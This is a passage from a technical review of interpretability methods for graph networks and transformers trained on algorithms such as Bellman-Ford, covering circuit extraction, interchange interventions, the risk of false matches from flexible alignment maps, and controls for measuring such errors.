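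He and colleagues stress that the connections removed along the way had been part of the working computation, whereas in other networks researchers had seen regularisation remove leftover circuits that held memorised examples or rules that didn't generalise. The delay can also be much longer. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which nodes had no edge to themselves, the final 17-connection circuit did not work alone until around epoch 18,000.

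Good test results don't show that a network has settled into its simplest form. The size of a circuit depends on when during training it is extracted, and a circuit with 73 connections may run the same algorithm as one with ten.

### The cut-off in the reachability shortcut

In the network that derives reachability from its distance value, the 11-connection circuit alone classified 98.3 per cent of test nodes correctly, while the full network classified all of them correctly. Without the circuit, the network's accuracy fell to 82.0 per cent, the same as labelling every node reachable.

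From the weights, He and colleagues read off the formula

$$r = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where $h$ is the activation that represents the distance. The network calls a node reachable if $r$ is positive. Setting $r$ to zero gives a cut-off of

$$h = \frac{2.6463}{0.2927} \approx 9.04$$

The network should classify a node with a larger activation as unreachable even if a path leads to it. Breadth-first search ignores edge weights, so a graph with heavier edges should reveal this shortcut. Suppose the activation equals the distance. On the example graph, c has a distance of 8 after two steps, so $r$ is 0.30 and c counts as reachable. If every edge is 20 per cent heavier, c's distance becomes 9.6, $r$ drops to −0.16, and the network should wrongly classify c as unreachable. This prediction is inferred from the published coefficients, and the paper does not test it.

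The cut-off is in units of activation, which may be a multiple of the distance. If the network stored half of each distance, for example, the cut-off would correspond to a distance of about 18. If it stored the distance itself, the cut-off would be just above 9, the longest distance on the main set of training paths (4 + 5). A threshold learned from those paths could plausibly fall there, but the match could also be a coincidence.

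The full network may also behave differently from its circuit. It correctly labels the 1.7 per cent of nodes that the circuit gets wrong, so connections outside the circuit must affect some labels. If the circuit's errors are reachable nodes with long distances, these other connections partly compensate for the cut-off, and the full network would fail only with still heavier edges. An experimenter could settle this by scaling up a test graph's weights and recording when the labels change in both the circuit and the full network. If the full network's labels never changed, the formula would not fully explain how it computes reachability.

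The same shortcut appeared in all four repeat runs. The test set, which included trees with many unreachable nodes, gave no sign of it.

### Seven algorithms in one network

The third network is closer to the usual benchmark models. One processor with 99,712 connections serves seven tasks, each with its own encoder and decoder. He and colleagues took four of the tasks from *SALSA-CLRS*, added three more in the same format, and trained the network on random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes.

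| Task | Accuracy on 16 nodes (%) | Accuracy on 80 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90 | 98.25 |
| Depth-first search | 70.73 | 36.42 |
| Dijkstra | 93.37 | 81.50 |
| Prim | 81.15 | 48.18 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.75 | 82.55 |
| Articulation points | 94.63 | 97.42 |
| Bridges (edges whose removal disconnects the graph) | 78.68 | 88.22 |

No theorem predicts the right circuits here, so He and colleagues judged each circuit by its effect on the network's answers. $N$ is the share of answers that change when the circuit is removed, and $S$ is the share that stay the same when only the circuit is left. The score is their harmonic mean, $2NS/(N+S)$, so a circuit with $N = 0.9$ and $S = 0.8$ scores 0.85. The paper's printed formulas seem to swap the two shares, but its captions and the definition in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) fit the reading given here.

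For most tasks on this denser network, both forms of attribution patching and the weight gradient found better circuits than ranking by weight. The weight gradient often did best, although it was the only method that missed the ten-connection circuit in the sparse network, a circuit that ranking by weight found. So success on a network with a known circuit doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do on a denser one.

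With $K = 500$, each circuit contained less than 1 per cent of the processor's connections. To compare two circuits, He and colleagues added up the absolute weights of the connections found in both and divided by the total for the connections found in either. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, which all use edge weights, overlapped considerably. So did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges, and the textbook methods for the last two are based on depth-first search. The overlap might explain why networks often learn related algorithms better together.

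The network's errors limit what we can learn about algorithms from these circuits. The score compares a circuit's answers with the network's, whether or not the network is correct. On 80-node graphs, nearly two thirds of the network's answers for depth-first search are wrong, so a circuit that reproduced every answer would describe the network well but would not implement depth-first search.

For the same reason, the overlap doesn't show that the network finds articulation points by running a depth-first search. It finds them with 97 per cent accuracy on graphs where its depth-first search is only 36 per cent accurate. This makes a shared, correct search unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the benchmark counts only one search tree as correct where several may be valid, and high accuracy on articulation points is easy to achieve if a graph has few of them.

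The choice of corrupted inputs may also have increased the overlap. For articulation points and bridges, the input is the graph's structure and a position number for each node. The corruption removes the numbers but keeps the structure, so the correct answer stays the same. The scores therefore mainly identify connections that process position numbers, which depth-first search also uses. He and colleagues mention altering the structure as an alternative.

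### What a circuit leaves open

A circuit shows which connections matter, but not which of the algorithm's variables each activation represents. Different algorithms can also have the same connections. A network that halved each neighbour's distance before adding the edge weight could have the same ten connections as the Bellman-Ford circuit, but after two steps it would give b a distance of 2/2 + 1 = 2 instead of 3.

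A person can read the weights of ten connections and see what they compute, but this is much harder with hundreds of connections in a dense network. The seven-task circuits also combine all nodes and all steps, so they can't show where the network keeps b's distance after step 2. Interchange interventions could test this, and a circuit would leave fewer places to search.

### Extracting rules from named concepts

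*Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes an older method that specifies the variables before training. The method trains graph networks to compute a few named yes-or-no concepts for each node or edge at every step, and to derive the algorithm's output from these concepts alone. To extract a rule, it rounds the concept values to true or false, lists the combinations that lead to each output in the training data, and simplifies the list into a logical formula.

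They tried this on breadth-first search, on a parallel method for colouring a graph so that neighbouring nodes get different colours, and on Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a connecting tree of minimum total weight by considering edges from lightest to heaviest.

| Algorithm | Concepts supplied | Example of an extracted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | node already visited; node has a visited neighbour | A node is visited if it has a visited neighbour. |
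| Parallel colouring | node coloured; node has priority; colours 1 to 5 seen among neighbours | An uncoloured node with priority gets colour 2 if it sees colour 1 but not colour 2. |
| Kruskal | lighter edges visited; ends in the same set; edge already in the tree | A new edge joins the tree if the lighter edges are done and its ends are in different sets. |

The rules also worked on larger graphs. On 100-node graphs, applying them to the network's own concepts gave final answers that were 100 per cent correct for breadth-first search, 99.1 per cent for colouring and 91.2 per cent for Kruskal.

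However, much of what the rules appear to reveal was already in the training data. Georgiev and colleagues chose the concepts based on the properties each algorithm uses, and trained the network on their correct values. For breadth-first search, the concept "has a visited neighbour" determines the whole update. Every node counts as its own neighbour, so the concept is true exactly when the node is marked as visited after the step. The extracted rule only sets the output equal to this concept.

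For colouring and Kruskal's algorithm, the researchers did not tell the network how to combine the concepts, so the rules contain more information. But a concept can still depend on a difficult computation that the rules don't explain. In the colouring task, for example, a node has priority if its number is higher than those of all its uncoloured neighbours, but the rule doesn't explain how the network compares the numbers. When the researchers supplied the correct value of this concept, the remaining concepts became almost perfectly accurate, so most of the errors came from this comparison.

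The rules for when to stop are the most independent result, because no one trained the network on a concept for stopping. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a combination of concepts that some node has exactly when the algorithm should continue. For breadth-first search, they found the correct condition, which is that some unvisited node has a visited neighbour. However, the search covered only eight possible conditions, since each of the two concepts can be required, excluded or ignored.

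*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) replaces strict logical rules with weighted sums of concept scores, which show how much each concept contributes to a prediction.

Georgiev and colleagues exclude shortest-path algorithms because the rules for these algorithms would need sums and minimums, which yes-or-no concepts can't directly express. One could supply a concept such as "this neighbour offers the shortest route" and extract a simple rule for predecessors, but the concept's training labels would already contain the results of the additions and comparisons that make up Bellman-Ford.

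## Ruling out matches that would succeed on any network

An alignment map can itself compute part of the algorithm. The swap test then succeeds because of the map, and might also succeed on a network that computes something else. To check for this, researchers have to run the same test in cases where it should fail, which they can construct because they know the algorithm.

### A map that takes the minimum

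Suppose a network stores two numbers at node b of the example graph, one for each route on offer: $p = 5$ through s and $q = 3$ through a. It takes the minimum only later, in its decoder. The claim that the network already stores b's distance at this point is therefore false. But an experimenter could choose a map with these coordinates:

$$m = \min(p, q), \qquad r = p - q$$

The map is invertible, because $m$ gives the smaller number, and $r$ gives the gap and shows which number is larger. In the base run, $m$ is 3 and $r$ is 2. In a source graph with offers of 4 and 10, $m$ is 4. Copying this 4 into the base run and translating back gives $p = 6$ and $q = 4$, so the decoder outputs 4, as if b's distance had been replaced. Every swap of this kind succeeds, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the map itself took the minimum.

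A rotation can only form weighted sums, so it can't take a minimum. For example, swapping the sum of the two offers would give $p = 8$ and $q = 6$, and the decoder would output 6 instead of 4.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between almost any algorithm and almost any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

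- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
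- The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

The match covers all swaps whose values come from real inputs, which are the swaps that researchers use in practice.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. It gives each ordinary state a code in which every entry identifies the input by itself. Suppose the base input has the code (17, 17) and the source input has (42, 42). Swapping in the source's first entry gives (42, 17). This code identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. No ordinary input has this code, so the map can translate it into any unused internal state, and the proof chooses one from which the network gives the required answer. Such a state is always available, because there are uncountably many states for each answer and only countably many codes.

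The theorem does not apply exactly to Bellman-Ford networks. It concerns networks that choose from a list of answers, such as predecessors, whereas a distance is a number. Taking a minimum also discards information about the larger offers, which can violate the second assumption. An experimenter who requires the same map at every node also prevents it from using the whole graph as a lookup key. Flexible maps are still not safe, because the map that took the minimum at node b used only that node's two numbers.

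### Matches with networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so the researchers also tried to find such maps by training. They used the equality task on which Geiger and colleagues had tested learned rotations. With rotations, accuracy again fell sharply in the third layer. With a flexible map, a ten-layer invertible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent.

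They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Ana. The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size.

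The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training. Results from linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely and approached a perfect match only at the end. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the maps supplied part of the answer.

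A low score with a flexible map is also hard to interpret. On the equality task, the researchers tested the hypothesis that the network stores a copy of its first input. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that the network did contain this information. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to the limited capacity of their map.

The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find any variable in any network. The paper offers no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two.

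### How many explanations fit one small network

Even with simple maps, several explanations can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested whether the usual criteria would single out one algorithm and one location in the network.

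They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. This gave an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that matched its variables. They tested only two algorithms, out of the 56 XOR formulas of the permitted depth. Both matched the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, and the two together had 159 different alignment maps, not counting maps that only narrowed the range of another.

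When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one alignment map, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

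These counts probably overstate the problem for Bellman-Ford. Ignoring added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and each variable has only two values, so different algorithms often predict the same result for a swap. A distance has many possible values, and a wrong algorithm would have to reproduce all their effects. The study also found fewer explanations when one network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Hints might also reduce the number of explanations, but nobody seems to have counted them for a step-trained network.

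The researchers argue that these explanations can still be useful, and that several may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network. Finding a unique explanation requires stricter criteria, such as requiring the algorithm to account for all of the network's states and giving a causal reason for leaving any component out. Choosing the smallest explanation would not be enough, because that could mean rejecting a completely different algorithm over one extra neuron.

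Some alternatives are compatible, such as the Bellman-Ford and breadth-first descriptions of the same network under different maps. Two algorithms conflict when they predict different results for the same swap under the same map.

### Linear maps and new inputs

The usual defence against flexible maps is to allow only linear ones. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each variable along a direction or in a flat subspace of their activity. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites studies in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

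Assuming linear storage is better justified for step-trained networks, because training with a linear hint decoder favours it. This justification covers only variables that have hints, which excludes the separate offers that a node compares before it takes the minimum.

Linear maps can also produce false matches, as *Parasite Features* shows with a thought experiment. A language model that uses singular and plural verbs correctly is given an extra neuron, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Another direction controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A linear map can tie the two together, so that raising the neuron by 2 also raises the verb direction by 2. Copying the subject's gender from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then changes "is" to "are". Only the map connects gender to the verb,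 but the swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb's number by the subject's gender.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The researchers also found such a map in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. This map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, gave the absurd gender rule strong effects in many layers.

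Their second case is more worrying because the false match looked plausible. When the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one. Rotations found no match for this variable, but the slightly more flexible map did. The researchers then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly needed them. This is strong evidence against the match but not proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

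Another defence is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting and is not guaranteed to work on new inputs. In the experiments, flexible maps did work on new sentences of the same kind, so they would have passed an ordinary held-out test. But their accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

### Swaps that leave the normal range

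A swap can also succeed by putting the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. *Parasite Features* summarises a debate about such cases. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described swaps that combine two directions. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it doesn't distinguish between inputs in ordinary runs but changes the output if someone alters it. They considered explanations based on such swaps unfaithful. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions is not in itself a mistake.

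Later work by Grant and colleagues, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, calls a departure from the network's usual representations harmless if it affects only what the rest of the network ignores, and pernicious if it activates unfamiliar states that influence the result.

For Bellman-Ford, an experimenter can compare each swapped vector with the vectors that nodes have in ordinary runs on many other graphs. If a swapped vector is much further from the nearest ordinary vector than ordinary vectors are from their own nearest neighbours, it is outside the normal range. The experimenter should report accuracy separately for swaps inside and outside that range. A match that depends on swaps outside the range is weak evidence of how the network normally works. But a match that passes this check can still be false, because a map like the one for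 gender and verbs can move the network into a state that is normal for some other input.

### Four controls

The first control is to fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to several untrained networks that have the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. A method fails if its score on these networks is about as high as its score on the trained network, or clearly higher than the score of a network that ignores every swap. This is the easiest control to pass, because the outputs of an untrained network rarely resemble distances.

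A harder control is a network that computes the same answers with a different algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the same distances as Bellman-Ford but processes one node at a time. At each step, it picks the unprocessed node with the smallest distance, updates any neighbour that has a shorter route through that node, and never changes the picked node's distance again. The table shows what each algorithm does on the example graph if someone raises a's distance from 2 to 6 after step 1.

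| After step | Bellman-Ford (s, a, b, c) | Dijkstra (s, a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with the swap | (0, 6, 5, ∞) | (0, 6, 5, ∞) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 5, 8) | (0, 6, 5, 8) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 3, 8) | (0, 6, 5, 8) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 3, 6) | (0, 6, 5, 8) |

Bellman-Ford repairs the error, as in the earlier swap test, but Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't, because it has already processed s. A method that reports Bellman-Ford in a network running Dijkstra's algorithm has failed. The experimenter must know that the network really runs Dijkstra's algorithm, since a network trained on its hints might have learned something closer to Bellman-Ford. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network is a good candidate because they checked its transitions by hand, but a test would have to swap the distances it keeps outside its vectors.

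The third control keeps the Bellman-Ford network and replaces the causal model with a deliberately wrong one. The wrong model should still give the right answers in ordinary runs, or it would be too easy to reject. For example, it could store the weight of the edge a–c as a variable $W$ after step 1 and compute b's next distance as

$$d_b = \min(5,\ d_a + 1) + (W - w_{ac})$$

In an ordinary run, $W$ equals $w_{ac}$ and the last term is zero. If the experimenter copies $W = 9$ from another graph into the example, where the edge has weight 7, the model predicts that b's distance rises from 3 to 5. In Bellman-Ford, the edge's weight does not affect b's distance this way. If the method still finds a map for $W$ with high accuracy, it can probably connect any stored quantity to the output. The gender rule was a control of this kind, and the map with the extra linear step failed it.

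The fourth control is the transfer test suggested earlier for step-trained networks, in which the experimenter fits the map on small graphs and applies it unchanged to large ones. A map that works like a lookup table has no entries for the large graphs. A sharp drop in accuracy counts against the method only if the experimenter knows that the network runs Bellman-Ford at both sizes.

### Counting false matches and misses

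With these controls, researchers can measure how often a method is wrong. They first decide what counts as a match, for example an accuracy of at least 90 per cent on the larger graphs. The false-match rate is how often the method reports a match when the claim is wrong. The miss rate is how often it reports no match when the claim is correct. To measure misses, researchers need networks known to run Bellman-Ford, such as compiled networks or sparse ones whose weights they have checked.

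The numbers in this example are invented:

| Test case | Number of cases | Matches with rotations | Matches with flexible maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford network, correct model | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Untrained network, Bellman-Ford model | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Dijkstra network, Bellman-Ford model | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Bellman-Ford network, wrong model | 20 | 4 | 17 |

Rotations miss 6 of the 40 correct claims, a miss rate of 15 per cent, and accept 6 of the 60 wrong ones, a false-match rate of 10 per cent. Flexible maps miss none of the correct claims but accept 54 of the 60 wrong ones, or 90 per cent. If half the claims researchers test are true, a match with rotations is correct about 89 per cent of the time (0.85 / 0.95). A match with flexible maps is correct only about 53 per cent of the time (1 / 1.9), hardly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A stricter threshold would reduce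 false matches but increase misses.

Researchers should report the false-match rate for each control separately, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases. Adding 100 untrained networks, all correctly rejected, would lower the overall rate for rotations from 10 to under 4 per cent, even though rotations would still accept one in five wrong causal models. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. A method that wrongly accepts 14 per cent of untrained networks has about a one-in-twenty chance of accepting none in a sample of 20.

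## Applying the results to networks trained only on answers

Most of the networks that people want to explain were trained only on inputs and final answers, not on the steps of an algorithm. A method's error rates on step-trained networks help predict its error rates on these networks only if both kinds of training lead to similar procedures, stored in similar ways. Researchers have compared the two kinds of training mainly by accuracy. In separate studies, they have worked out what some answer-only networks, mostly small transformers, compute.

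### The same networks with and without hints

The most direct comparison trains one architecture twice, with and without the hint losses. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, did this for all thirty CLRS algorithms with three processors. They tested the networks on larger inputs than those used in training:

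| Processor | Average with hints (%) | Average without hints (%) | Algorithms with a better score without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing between all nodes | 51.0 | 60.0 | 22 of 30 |
| Pointer Graph Network | 52.3 | 57.0 | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention | 44.7 | 49.5 | 16 of 30 |

Hints lowered the average for every processor, but this result is now mostly of historical interest because Ibarz and colleagues raised the 51 per cent baseline in the first row to 76 per cent, also with hints. The comparison is also unfair to the Pointer Graph Network, which uses hints to decide which nodes exchange messages. Without hints, its nodes exchange no messages on tasks that don't come with a graph.

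Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, used the stronger processor of Ibarz and colleagues. They pointed out that switching off hints usually removes part of the network as well, namely the path that decodes the hints after each step and encodes them again for the next. They kept a path of this kind but gave it no targets. These are some of their scores on inputs of size 64:

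| Algorithm | With hints (%) | No hints, path removed (%) | No hints, path kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.95 |
| Bellman-Ford | 96.7 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| Dijkstra | 93.4 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Depth-first search | 39.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 90.7 |

With the path in place, the networks without hints beat the networks with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. Part of the gain may come from other changes, since Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also removed the position numbers from most tasks and changed the number of steps. But networks that used hints to learn to ignore whatever doesn't affect the next step beat the networks without hints on 14 of the 17 tasks with scores for both. So hints can help or hurt, depending on how researchers use them. Saldyt and Kambhampati's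 scores without hints are consistent with these mixed results.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the two kinds of network follow the same procedure. For insertion sort, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also recorded how many of the final pointers were in place after each step. The network trained without hints had almost all of them in place within the first few steps. The network trained on hints changed its pointers in a more sequential order, but its intermediate predictions had little connection to its final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that a network trained on hints may learn the hint sequence as a separate task. If so, the hints would be a poor reference for checking how even that network computes its answer.

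The early settling may be specific to sorting, since distant nodes of a sparse graph can't exchange information so quickly. But even on graphs, the steps of an answer-only network don't necessarily match an algorithm's steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran their graph networks for five steps per node, or 320 steps on a 64-node graph, while breadth-first search on the benchmark's dense graphs finishes in about two steps.

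Final answers may also not show which algorithm a network has learned. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that on a tree, breadth-first and depth-first search give every node the same predecessor, so answers on trees can't distinguish the two. They also trained a network on depth-first search without hints. It was perfect on ordinary 16-node graphs but failed on 16-node graphs taken from the first quarter of a larger graph, where the position numbers ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1. Depth-first search uses only the order of these numbers, so the network had learned a procedure that works on a narrower range of inputs.

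### Rewards in place of steps

*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation of an algorithm's steps with reinforcement learning, where a network tries actions and receives a reward for good results. In the paper's framework, GNARL, the network only chooses nodes or edges, and an ordinary program updates the state. For Bellman-Ford, the network picks an edge, and the program checks whether that edge offers a shorter route.

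Networks trained to imitate the algorithm's choices correctly solved 93.6 per cent of 64-node graphs for Bellman-Ford and all of them for breadth-first search. Networks trained only on rewards also solved breadth-first search perfectly in the best setting, but no Bellman-Ford run exceeded 40 per cent on the validation graphs.

The best reward gave much more information than a final answer, because it measured after every choice how many more nodes had a path of the correct length. A single reward at the end for a correct solution is closer to training only on answers. With that reward, one of five breadth-first runs solved every test graph and the other four solved none.

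Networks trained to imitate optimal solutions don't always do better than networks trained on rewards. On minimum vertex cover, where the goal is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, the reward-trained networks did slightly better. On the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through all nodes, they did much worse on large graphs. With 1,000 nodes, their tours were 45 per cent longer than the best possible, compared with 12 per cent for imitation.

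An interpretability method would find little of Bellman-Ford in GNARL's network, which only decides the order in which to pick edges. The program stores the distances and does the additions and comparisons, so changing a distance would mostly test the program.

### Search in graphs and trees

The transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* receive a directed acyclic graph, a start node and a goal, and are trained to name the next node on a path to the goal without being shown the steps of a search. The paper tests in detail its hypothesis that they use path merging, in which each layer joins sets of reachable nodes.

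The researchers set each attention weight in turn to zero or to a large value, and recorded which changes affected the network's answer or a later weight that mattered. For each important weight, they then changed one node name or position in the input to see what information the weight depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried all of the path's nodes to the final position. Across 2,000 examples, path merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers, but the method did not find it in a network with random weights.

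This is good evidence that the merges occur and matter. It is weaker evidence that the merges are the whole procedure, because the analysis discards operations that fit neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or goal. The paper acknowledges that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. Swapping one node's set for another and predicting the network's new answer would be a stricter test.

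The networks also merged less efficiently than the hypothesis permits. Many merges joined smaller sets than were available at that layer, probably because the networks had more layers than they needed. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also worked on searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not on longer ones.

Transformers still had difficulty learning to search when they were shown the steps. When the researchers trained them to continue a depth-first search from its list of visited nodes, three layers were enough for every graph size tested. But training still got harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not help.

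In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to write the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. It was right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. They found that it works backwards from the goal. Suppose the root r has children a and b, and a has children c and d. If the goal is d, the network climbs from d to a and from a to r, so the first step from r must be to a. The network doesn't need to search, because each node has only one parent.

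The first layer collects the two ends of each edge in one place, and each later layer can climb one edge, which allows five in total. A probe identified the edge perfectly after the first layer. To test the climbing, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity that should mean the same thing. They replaced each layer's attention output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the network climbs as described, its answer should not change. In terms of the loss $L$, the share of performance that survives is

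$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a network that guesses. The share was close to 100 per cent for paths of up to five edges.

An attention head with no influence on the output would pass this test too. But on longer paths, the same replacements in the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads do affect the output there and must do something other than climb. For these paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once and joins the pieces. If that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic based on whether the current node's children are leaves. Testing only short paths would have missed two of the three mechanisms.

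A network can also write out the path from the goal to the root in its answer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write this path and then reverse it. The written steps are training targets, much like hints, so the result does not show what training only on answers would produce.

### Shortest paths from distances between edges

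Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in unweighted graphs of up to 10 nodes, and the networks reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. The first layer seems to place the graph's edges in a space where edges near each other in the graph lie close together, and the second layer uses these distances to choose the next node. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence of dynamic programming methods such as Bellman-Ford.

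Their account uses the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. A spectral embedding then gives each node of the line graph a position, using the eigenvectors of the matrix

$$L = D - A$$

where $A$ records which nodes are joined and the diagonal matrix $D$ counts each node's neighbours. Cohen and colleagues use a version of $L$ rescaled by these counts, and take the eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues.

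For the four-node example graph without its weights, the first two of these eigenvectors give the following positions, up to rotation and scale:

| Edge | Position |
|---|---|
| s–a | (1, 0) |
| s–b | (0, 1) |
| a–b | (0, 0) |
| a–c | (0, −1) |
| b–c | (−1, 0) |

Edges that share an endpoint are at most 1.41 apart, while s–a and b–c, which don't share one, are 2 apart. To get from s to c, one can look for the edge at s that is closest to an edge at c. Both s–a and s–b are 1.41 away from an edge at c, and both begin a shortest path.

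In the trained networks, some attention heads in the second layer focus on the edges at the current node and others on the edges at the target. The edge vectors after the first layer also correlate strongly with the spectral positions. Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that follows this procedure, and it scored 99.3 per cent.

The similar scores are weak evidence for the spectral account, because breadth-first search would find a shortest path every time and so would also succeed wherever the network does. Checking whether the program and the network fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The network's failures suggest an approximate method, since they usually occur where other paths are only slightly longer than the shortest. But attention patterns and correlations don't show that the network uses the spectral positions. An interchange test could check this by moving one edge's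 vector to another edge's position and seeing whether the path changes as the procedure predicts.

### How the training graphs can select the algorithm

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that one architecture can learn either an algorithm or a shortcut, depending on its training graphs. Each network receives a matrix $A$, which has 1s on the diagonal and wherever an edge joins two nodes, and has to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $k$ edges apart, so computing powers of $A$ is a textbook way to solve the task.

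They analyse a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output beside its input. It starts from $[I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With the simplest choice of weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the first layer adds

$$(I + A^2)\,[I,\ A] = [I + A^2,\ A + A^3]$$

One layer therefore reaches three edges, and a second layer combines these results to reach nine. In general, $L$ layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ edges apart. Ye and colleagues prove that no such network with non-negative weights can solve all graphs with longer distances.

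The shortcut ignores paths and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sparse random graphs of 20 nodes. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but almost always failed on two separate chains of ten nodes. Connected nodes in those chains are at most nine edges apart, so two layers would have been enough. The transformers also failed on two separate groups of ten nodes with every possible edge inside each group. A rule based on neighbour counts can't separate these groups, because every node has nine neighbours.

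According to the analysis of training, graphs within the network's reach strengthen the matrix method, while those beyond its reach strengthen the shortcut. Both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm when trained only on graphs within reach. So a researcher who identifies the algorithm in one network trained only on answers can't assume that the same architecture runs it after training on other graphs.

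### Counters and hidden states

The networks in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* receive a sequence of demonstration tokens and must produce the same number of response tokens. No training target states the count. One possible program counts up during the demonstration and down during the response, so after five demonstration tokens and two responses, its count is 3. If the network uses this program and an experimenter replaces the 3 with a count of 1 from another run, the network should produce one more token and stop.

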